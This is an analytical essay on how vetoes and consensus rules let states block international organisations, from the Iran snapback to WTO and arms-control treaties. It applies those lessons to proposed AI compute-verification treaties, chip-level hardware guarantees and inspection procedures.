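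### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed in resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions on Iran. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the negotiators added a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise the old sanctions came back, so a veto could only help restore them.

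Snapback depended on agreement about who could start it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in 2020, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected that claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim, because they had stayed in the deal. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. Russia replied that they had skipped the deal's process for settling disputes (UN News, 2025). On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a resolution to continue the relief (*Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Arms Control Today).

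A week later, Russia and China proposed delaying the return of sanctions on Iran by six months, but the proposal failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time the next day (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN*, 2025).

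Both resolutions fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so no veto decided the outcome. Snapback still made the difference, because the nine members that voted against a delay had enough votes for an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

Russia and China refused to accept the result. Russia says that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's business with Iran ended then. France replies that snapback had already revived resolution 1929, one of the old sanctions resolutions, three weeks earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) records the exchange.

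Snapback also revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council had to appoint the panel's members by consensus and never did. When the panel's mandate came up for renewal in September 2026, eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The two countries had also opposed reactivating the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

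So the drafters made sure that the return of sanctions couldn't be blocked but didn't protect the monitoring, much as the WTO's founders had protected rulings but not the appointment of judges. They could have named a standing list of experts in resolution 2231, ready to start work as soon as the sanctions returned, with a mandate lasting as long as the sanctions. As with North Korea, governments that want to enforce the sanctions must now gather their own evidence.

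Snapback also restored all the UN sanctions at once, which made it unsuitable for small breaches. Iran began to exceed its enrichment limits in 2019, but the Europeans waited six years to use snapback. When they did, Iran moved to suspend its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. A year later Britain complained that Iran was keeping inspectors out. A procedure that restored sanctions in stages might have let the Europeans act sooner, and would have left Iran with more to lose by expelling inspectors.

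### Ignoring the accused state's objection

In January 1992, the members of a European security conference, now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), agreed on an exception to their consensus rule. They could act without the consent of a state in "clear, gross and uncorrected" violation of its commitments. The exception, called consensus minus one, allowed only political steps outside that state's territory. In July the members used it to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia.

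Yugoslavia could not block its suspension, but it could retaliate where the organisation still needed its consent. In 1993 it refused to let the organisation's observers stay longer in Kosovo and two other regions, so they had to leave.

The rule worked in 1992 because no other member was willing to object on Yugoslavia's behalf. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly through Belarus, the OSCE could not suspend Russia in the same way because Belarus would have objected.

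A large organisation is especially likely to include a state that will side with the accused. If the accused state always objects and each other member has an independent 5 percent chance of supporting it, the chance of a block under consensus minus one is 37 percent in a body of ten and 94 percent in a body of 57, the size of the OSCE. Ignoring two objections instead of one would cut those figures to about 7 and 78 percent. Real allies are much more reliable than this calculation assumes, so a state with two close allies could still block a decision even if two objections were ignored.

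The OSCE has done better with a procedure that needs no vote. Under its Moscow Mechanism, created in 1991, any ten members can order an expert inquiry into a particularly serious threat to human rights in another member state. Seventeen members did so in September 2020, after a disputed election in Belarus. Belarus refused to cooperate, but the expert published a report within two months.

In 2022, Russia ended the OSCE's large monitoring mission in Ukraine by refusing to renew its mandate, which required consensus. It could not stop a Moscow Mechanism inquiry into the war, which 45 states had requested and which did not require consensus. But the inquiry consisted of three experts working for a few weeks, while the mission had kept hundreds of monitors in the country for eight years. Governments probably tolerate a procedure that so few states can start because the resulting inquiries are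 small.

### Taking a finished text to a vote

When India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. According to Ebo and Prizeman, Russia complained that this departed from established practice, but accepted the move because of what it called the exceptional situation and insisted that the vote set no precedent.

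Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, did much the same in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected at the final negotiating conference. Some delegates argued that such overwhelming support still counted as consensus, but the conference president disagreed. Within a week, the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

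In both cases, the supporters acted only after they had a complete text. Years of talks under the consensus rule had already won concessions from the major powers, and nobody had to renegotiate them. Waiting until the last day to block is therefore risky, because by then the others have a text to vote on. An opponent does better to prevent any text from emerging, as members of the Conference on Disarmament have done since 1996.

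The test ban's supporters won the vote but left India, which had tried to block the treaty, with another veto. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear technology, including India, have ratified it. India had objected to that condition. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Other holdouts include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it.

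Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limited the damage from missing ratifications by setting up its monitoring network without waiting for them. The network's stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. They can detect an explosion from a distance, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. Supporters of a blocked inspectorate could also start with monitoring that doesn't require access to the other side's territory.

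### Starting again without the major powers

Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left the existing negotiations before they had a treaty text. In 1996, the parties to the convention on conventional weapons, which later hosted the talks on autonomous weapons, failed to agree on a comprehensive landmine ban. Canada then invited willing states to Ottawa, and they signed a treaty in December 1997. Ebo and Prizeman write that slow progress on cluster munitions led to a similar process in Oslo, which produced a second treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join either treaty.

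These treaties achieved a good deal without the countries that didn't join. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States restricted its own use of mines for many years despite staying outside the treaty. Campaigners often present this as proof that a strong treaty can create a norm that binds outsiders too.

The war in Ukraine has weakened that argument. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and over the following winter Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban. A state that feels safe can give up a weapon its neighbour keeps, but how long that lasts depends largely on how the neighbour behaves.

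Forum shifting therefore works best when the willing states can achieve most of the benefit among themselves. The MPIA meets this condition, since two members can settle their dispute whatever the United States does. The OPCW's vote on Syria and the monitoring team for North Korea met it to a lesser extent, because investigators could collect evidence from abroad. Forum shifting would work less well for a limit on dangerous AI development if the companies closest to breaching it were in countries that stayed out.

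### Posts, budgets and technical decisions

A charter can also make routine decisions harder to block. The WTO could have protected its judges with rules like those of the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect that court's judges by majority vote, with no veto, and the court's statute keeps judges in office until their seats are filled.

Britain, a permanent member of the Council, tested this system in 2017. Its candidate had majority support in the Council, but the Assembly preferred an Indian judge. After several rounds of voting, Britain withdrew its candidate and had no judge on the court for the first time since 1946. Even a permanent member had no way to leave the seat empty, although Britain was competing for the seat and not trying to disable the court.

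Renewable terms let governments punish judges for past rulings. A WTO appeals judge served four years and could serve four more, but a government could refuse the second term. A single longer term removes that threat, but members are stuck with a poor judge for longer. A rule that keeps officials in place until members replace them has the same drawback if a blocker likes the incumbent.

Organisations usually protect against budget deadlock by carrying the old budget forward until members agree on a new one. The OSCE's members approved a budget for 2021, then repeatedly deadlocked over later ones. The organisation has stayed open by spending in instalments based on the 2021 figures. But if prices rise by 5 percent a year, a budget frozen for four years buys about 18 percent less, and it includes no money for new tasks. Linking the carried-over budget to inflation would prevent the loss in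 purchasing power, although members could still withhold their contributions.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a model for technical decisions. Its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority overall, including majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds every member without further ratification.

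Members have always reached these decisions by consensus, so no determined blocker has tested the voting rule. The option to vote may have helped, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise. Adding a new family of chemicals took much longer. In 2009, several countries proposed covering hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. India, Saudi Arabia and others resisted formal negotiations until 2015, and members agreed on an amendment only in 2016. It binds only the states that ratify it. HFCs also raised harder questions about cost, so the voting rule explains only part of the difference in speed.

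### The case for keeping vetoes

Strong states may leave or refuse to join a body that can outvote them. Wolfe and Ungphakorn argue that if WTO members voted to abolish American farm subsidies or open Japan's rice market, the losing government would not comply and the trading system would unravel. The United States has written into law that its negotiators should keep the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus.

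Smaller states defend the veto too. African, Caribbean and Pacific governments told the WTO in 2024 that consensus gives every country an equal say. Wolfe and Ungphakorn think this is naive, because powerful countries can press weaker ones to drop their objections. In 2020, campaigners for a waiver of patent rules during the COVID-19 pandemic had argued the opposite, that consensus let a rich minority overrule everyone else. A veto is more useful to governments that can withstand pressure, but small states would have even less bargaining power without one.

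A strong state that cannot block a decision may leave instead, as Japan did in 1933. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, normally required unanimity but did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. Its Assembly condemned Japan's seizure of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan opposed. The Japanese delegation walked out, and Japan announced its withdrawal the next month. The League could still make decisions, but it had lost what little influence it had over Japan.

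The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the usual example of a strong state refusing to join. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and insisted on keeping its veto in the Security Council. In December 1946, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

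The veto clause gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, so the Soviet government could expect to lose almost every vote. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original American proposal, thought the clause added nothing of value and would almost certainly make the Soviets reject the plan. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were.

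But the plan had other problems. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and factories to foreigners. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and had little reason to stop while only the Americans had one. The plan would probably have failed even with the veto intact, so it is weaker evidence for the objection than its reputation suggests.

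The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in 1957, even though its board decides by majority and no member has a veto. They could accept this because the agency had no right to inspect their weapons programmes. The board can still reach decisions that major powers dislike. In September 2026, Massoud reports, it voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. But the Council decides on any penalty, and Russia and China have vetoes there.

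A sensible compromise is to let governments veto new obligations but not checks on the ones they have already accepted. The WTO tried this but ran into trouble because the United States believed that its judges were creating new obligations under the guise of enforcing old ones. The WTO could have given members a practical way to overturn such rulings. In theory, three quarters of the members can already do so by adopting a binding interpretation of the agreements, but they have never used this power because they refuse to vote.

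The WTO's founders handled compliance better. A government that loses a dispute can keep its illegal trade barrier if it accepts retaliation or offers compensation, so it doesn't have to choose between obeying and leaving. An AI body could offer the same choice for minor breaches, such as late reports. This would make little sense for breaches that could cause a catastrophe. For those, a powerful state may well refuse to join without a veto.

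| Remedy | Attack it resisted | Remaining weak point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse consensus | Vetoes by governments that lost trade disputes | Ordinary consensus for appointing judges | Members can hardly correct a bad ruling |
| Interim arbitration (MPIA) | The blocking of WTO judges | Leaves out the United States; depends on the WTO's budget | Members and outsiders get different treatment |
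| Snapback | Russian and Chinese opposition to restoring sanctions on Iran | Monitors still need consensus and a renewed mandate | A blunt penalty that may cost inspectors their access |
| Consensus minus one | Yugoslavia's objection to its own suspension | One loyal friend can block it | The suspended state may expel observers |
| Inquiry at the request of ten states | Belarus's refusal to cooperate in 2020 | No power to enter a country that refuses | Inquiries stay small and short |
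| Vote on a finished text | India's block in 1996; three objectors in 2013 | Ratification rules can bring the veto back | Outvoted states may stay out |
| New treaty among willing states | Deadlock over landmines and cluster munitions | Members leave when outsiders threaten them | Major powers remain unbound |
| Judges stay until replaced | None aimed at closing the court; Britain lost a contested seat in 2017 | Blockers can protect an incumbent they like | Poor judges may stay too long |
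| Old budget carries over | Deadlock over the OSCE's budget | Inflation and unpaid dues | No money for new tasks |
| Technical changes by qualified majority | No serious attempt so far | New subjects still need ratification | States must accept changes they opposed |

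## Where could the proposed AI verification treaties be blocked?

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty would let its two leading powers veto new obligations and the checks on existing ones. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

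The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site open to inspectors.

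### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. A Technical Body below it, led by a Director-General, would track chips, monitor their use and define which research is banned. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | What happens in a deadlock |
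|---|---|---|
| Training run between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | The run does not start |
| Technical definitions and inspection methods | The Technical Body, unless a Council member vetoes the change | The old rule stays |
| Emergency tightening of limits | The Director-General for 30 days, then both Council members | The tighter limit lapses |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | Both Council members | No inspection |
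| Finding that a party broke the treaty | Both Council members | No finding |
| Director-General and budget | Both Council members | The draft names no fallback |
| Amendments | Both Council members | The text stays as it is |
| Force against a suspected violator | Any party alone | The party can go ahead |

A single member can therefore block a decision. The draft allows the Council to expand, but each new member would also have a veto. If each member has a 5 percent chance of blocking, as in the earlier voting examples, going from two members to five would raise the chance of a block from about 10 to 23 percent.

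Deadlock does the least harm when the decision is whether to approve a training run. If the American and Chinese inspectors disagree, the run waits, which is consistent with the aim of a treaty meant to hold AI back, and companies can go on using their existing models. One government could refuse all of the other's applications out of spite, but the other could do the same in return.

Emergency limits are much easier to block. The Director-General can immediately lower the computing limits, shrink the largest unmonitored cluster or widen the list of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. To defeat the change, a Council member only has to withhold its approval for 30 days. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same limit again. It also sets no deadline for vetoing an ordinary technical decision, so a member could accept a new inspection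 method and veto it months later, when inspectors start to find things.

Keeping the old limits also loosens them in effect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now could achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The treaty's research ban is supposed to slow this progress, but if it works badly, a member that wants looser limits can get them by blocking every attempt to tighten them. Members could also dispute what the ban covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the draft as its working example, takes no position on which research should be forbidden.

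Only Council members pay for the regular budget. If the United States and China split the cost equally, either could halve the budget by withholding its share.

The draft treaty has no end date, so its inspectors can't lose their mandate at a renewal vote the way the investigators in Syria did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the American-Soviet nuclear treaty of 1991, perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. START had a 15-year term, after which the parties were to agree on a five-year extension, and either could leave with six months' notice. The AI draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing state must also give up or disable its large chip clusters. A great power that had decided to leave would probably ignore that condition.

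### Why the authors included vetoes

Scher and colleagues include the vetoes mainly because they think no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Neither government is likely to join a body that the other could turn against it. Scher and colleagues also want few enough decision-makers to change the rules quickly, and they value consensus because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure.

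The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered, and each government also runs its own verification effort using its intelligence services. China could therefore use its veto to stop the Council from acting on a report, but not to stop the United States from reading it, and the same limit applies to the United States.

These are good reasons for a veto over new obligations but weaker ones for a veto over inspections. The draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, but reverses the default. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Blocking an inspection therefore takes 31 governments under the convention and one under the AI draft.

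The United States and China both joined the convention on those terms, so great powers can accept inspections they cannot veto. But they may have conceded less than it seems, because American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national-security grounds, and no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

### Chips that need signatures

A treaty would need fewer council decisions if AI chips enforced its rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with an added security processor that checks each computation against a set of rules. Such a chip could block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. A government that wanted to abandon the rules would have to break the chips' protection or make new chips without it.

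In the basic design, the chips accept new rules only if every "approver" has signed them cryptographically. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that owners have to install the latest version. A chip with expired rules locks down.

By itself, this would let one approver shut down AI chips worldwide by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority of approvers extend the current rules, which keeps the chips running even if one approver refuses to sign. One approver can still block new rules.

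If an extension needed only one signature, a government could sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If it needed two and there were only three approvers, any two acting together could make demands of the third by refusing to extend. One suggested safeguard is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, though the details are left to further research.

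The alternative to individual vetoes is to let any *k* of *n* parties approve new rules. If approval takes seven of ten parties, any four can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as *n* − *k*, which would be three. They expect major states to insist on an individual veto anyway, because a majority could write rules that slowed down only the chips or models one country relied on.

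They also consider accepting the veto rather than designing around it. If AI development could threaten everyone's survival, requiring every major stakeholder's consent may be reasonable. Approvers would then have no reason to prevent a shutdown, because the rule is meant to stop research until everyone agrees. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) makes a related case for binding vetoes on AI, arguing that they work best at specific decision points, as when nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium's chemistry.

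A veto over all chips would also switch off AI systems that people already depend on. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a veto would be most feasible if it covered only the chips used for research. Other chips would fall back on a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of permitted computing that no later vote could take away. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would also make *k*-of-*n* voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could reject the new rules and keep its everyday AI. But they think the baseline would be very hard to build into early chips, and that major states would still refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely.

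Blocking is most dangerous when the state doing it can bypass the limits its own chips are supposed to enforce. A state might find a flaw that lets it do this, then refuse to sign the update that fixes the flaw, while every other state remains bound. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this could make key states reject rules enforced by chips.

In a simplified version of their reasoning, a state values today's balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating is worthwhile only when the race carries less than an 11 percent risk of catastrophe. If a hidden flaw raises its chance of winning to 90 percent, that threshold rises to 26 percent. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement in which chips only report what they do would probably be more stable,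 because a state that caught another cheating could free itself at once.

### Certifying whole countries

An older proposal tried to use trade to make enforcement the default. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. In the stricter version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Members would then have to act together to avoid punishing a violator, much as under reverse consensus.

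An opponent would therefore focus on the certificates. The proposal leaves the board's voting rule open, listing weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give some states more influence. Trager and colleagues expected this to be difficult because the great powers want different things from AI, whereas the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They suggested reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for leaders in nuclear technology, and considered setting up the organisation outside the UN.

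National regulators would inspect their own companies. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets a government that wants to shield a national champion control much of the evidence. A large economy could do more damage by leaving. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, a cascade of others might follow, because the threat of losing trade holds the system together.

### How much can inspectors prove?

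The value of a vote to inspect depends on what inspectors can find out. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verifying rules on data-centre computing, but not rules on AI-enabled weapons. They rate the verifiability of weapons rules as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious preparation.

They also point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They imagine a system that verifies 80 percent of a country's computing hardware with complete certainty and ask how much the other 20 percent should worry its rivals. The answer depends on what the agreement is for, so an opponent can always call the gap unacceptable. Members could make that harder by writing down, before they sign, how much uncertainty they will tolerate.

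Without a fixed deadline for handing over data, an inspected government could stall verification. Much of the checking would happen after the event. A data centre would record a cryptographic commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about its data but lets inspectors confirm later that they have received the real data. Automated tests would then run on the data in a jointly secured facility. The government could justify a long delay before the handover by arguing that old secrets are less sensitive, which is a legitimate reason to wait, though its rivals would want the data sooner.

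If automated tests were inconclusive, human assessors could look more closely, but only at material the inspected government agreed to show them. The country hosting the joint facility could also seize it. One of the report's more speculative ideas would work without anyone's cooperation in a crisis. If a sealed container of chips lost contact with its monitors for more than a set number of seconds, its owner would automatically have to bring it in for reinspection.

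### Ten days to act

Suppose a whistleblower's report and satellite images suggest that an ally of China is training a banned model at an undeclared site and will finish in ten days. The United States has the evidence and wants inspectors to go in. The problem would be the same if an American ally were training the model and China had the evidence.

Under the draft treaty's dispute procedure, the ally would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The United States could then ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If China agreed at once, the ally would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, or by about the sixth day. The draft also lets a party request an inspection directly, so inspectors could arrive as early as the first day.

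But the Council has no deadline for deciding, and China could keep asking for more information until the ten days were over, without ever refusing. Even if China agreed, the ally would have to accept the inspectors chosen. The Technical Body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should shorten any dispute over who is sent, but the draft does not say that a party must accept everyone on them.

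The United States could still act alone. The draft lets any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, provided they are necessary and proportionate. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself.

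So China could veto the inspection that might show whether the evidence was right, but not an attack based on that evidence. Such an attack could be a mistake, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort and hope that the threat of it will deter violations. That threat might also persuade China to let inspectors in. If it did not, China's veto would leave its ally in more danger than an inspection would.

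Hardware rules would block the banned run without anyone having to meet if the ally's chips had intact security processors. But an undeclared site would probably use chips that lacked the processor or had been tampered with. If the current rules did not cover the run, new ones would need every approver's signature, including China's. Waiting for the old rules to expire would not help much, because 90-day rules have only about a one-in-nine chance of expiring in any given ten days, and a majority could extend them.

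Aarne and Petrie also describe operating licences that governments could withhold from particular chips. To prevent abuse, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running. China alone could then keep an ally's chips running. If every major state had to sign, any one of them could switch off any country's chips, which few governments would accept.

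The International AI Organization could hardly complete an audit in ten days, and the ally could still use chips it already had after losing its certificate. Individual governments could move faster. Trager and colleagues give the example of a plane that crashed in 2015 after taking off from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh. Britain stopped flights to and from the resort without needing a decision by the UN's aviation agency. A threat to close major markets might persuade the ally to pause, but only if it cared more about trade than about finishing the model.

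Most of the tools that Harack and colleagues describe would not cover an undeclared site. Satellites might reveal a large building and its power supply, but not what computations were running inside. China might therefore have honest doubts about the evidence. The United States could test those doubts by asking what further evidence would be enough, or by offering inspectors from neutral countries. If China rejected every team and named no evidence that would satisfy it, the United States would have a much stronger case that China was obstructing deliberately.

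### Moving the default

Some of the remedies below come from the proposals, and others would fit them.

| Proposal | Blocking minority | Default outcome | Funding and renewal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | One of two Council members | No inspection; emergency limits lapse | Council members pay; no end date | A yearly quota of inspections that each member can order alone |
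| Hardware rules signed by all approvers | One approver, for new rules | Chips lock unless a majority extends the old rules | Parties would have to agree on funding; rules expire every few months | Majority extension and a baseline ruleset, as the authors suggest |
| Hardware rules signed by *k* of *n* | *n* − *k* + 1 votes | The same, if the extension rule is kept | The same | A baseline ruleset for outvoted states |
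| International AI Organization | One under consensus; otherwise depends on the board's rule | Trade bans on uncertified countries continue | Founders would have to agree on both | Automatic loss of the certificate for refusing an audit |
| Oxford verification schemes | The inspected government, for access by human assessors | Unclear results stay unresolved | Parties would have to agree on both | Fixed deadlines for data and automatic reinspection |

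The draft treaty could improve its emergency limits without taking away anyone's veto. A limit could stay in force after 30 days unless any Council member objected in writing and gave reasons, so no member could end it by staying silent.

Challenge inspections need a bigger change. Under reverse consensus, an inspection would go ahead unless both Council members opposed it. Each could then send inspectors to any suspected site in the other's territory, up to the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. Each government would worry, with some reason, that the other was looking for military or commercial secrets.

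A quota would require less of the two Council members. Each could order, say, five inspections a year without the other's consent, and any further inspections would need both to agree. START is a precedent, since the two sides inspected each other directly and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. A member that used up its quota looking for secrets would have no inspections left to order on its own in a real emergency.

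The inspectors could come from a list that every party had approved in advance, so nobody could object to them during a crisis. In the ten-day case, they could reach the site on the first or second day. The ally could still keep them out, as Iraq did, but other governments would then see an open refusal instead of a stalled discussion in the Council.

The United States and China might reject even five inspections of undeclared sites a year. But the draft already asks them to accept continuous monitoring of their declared data centres and to let each other's inspectors approve their training runs. A government willing to accept those terms would give up relatively little more by allowing these inspections too.
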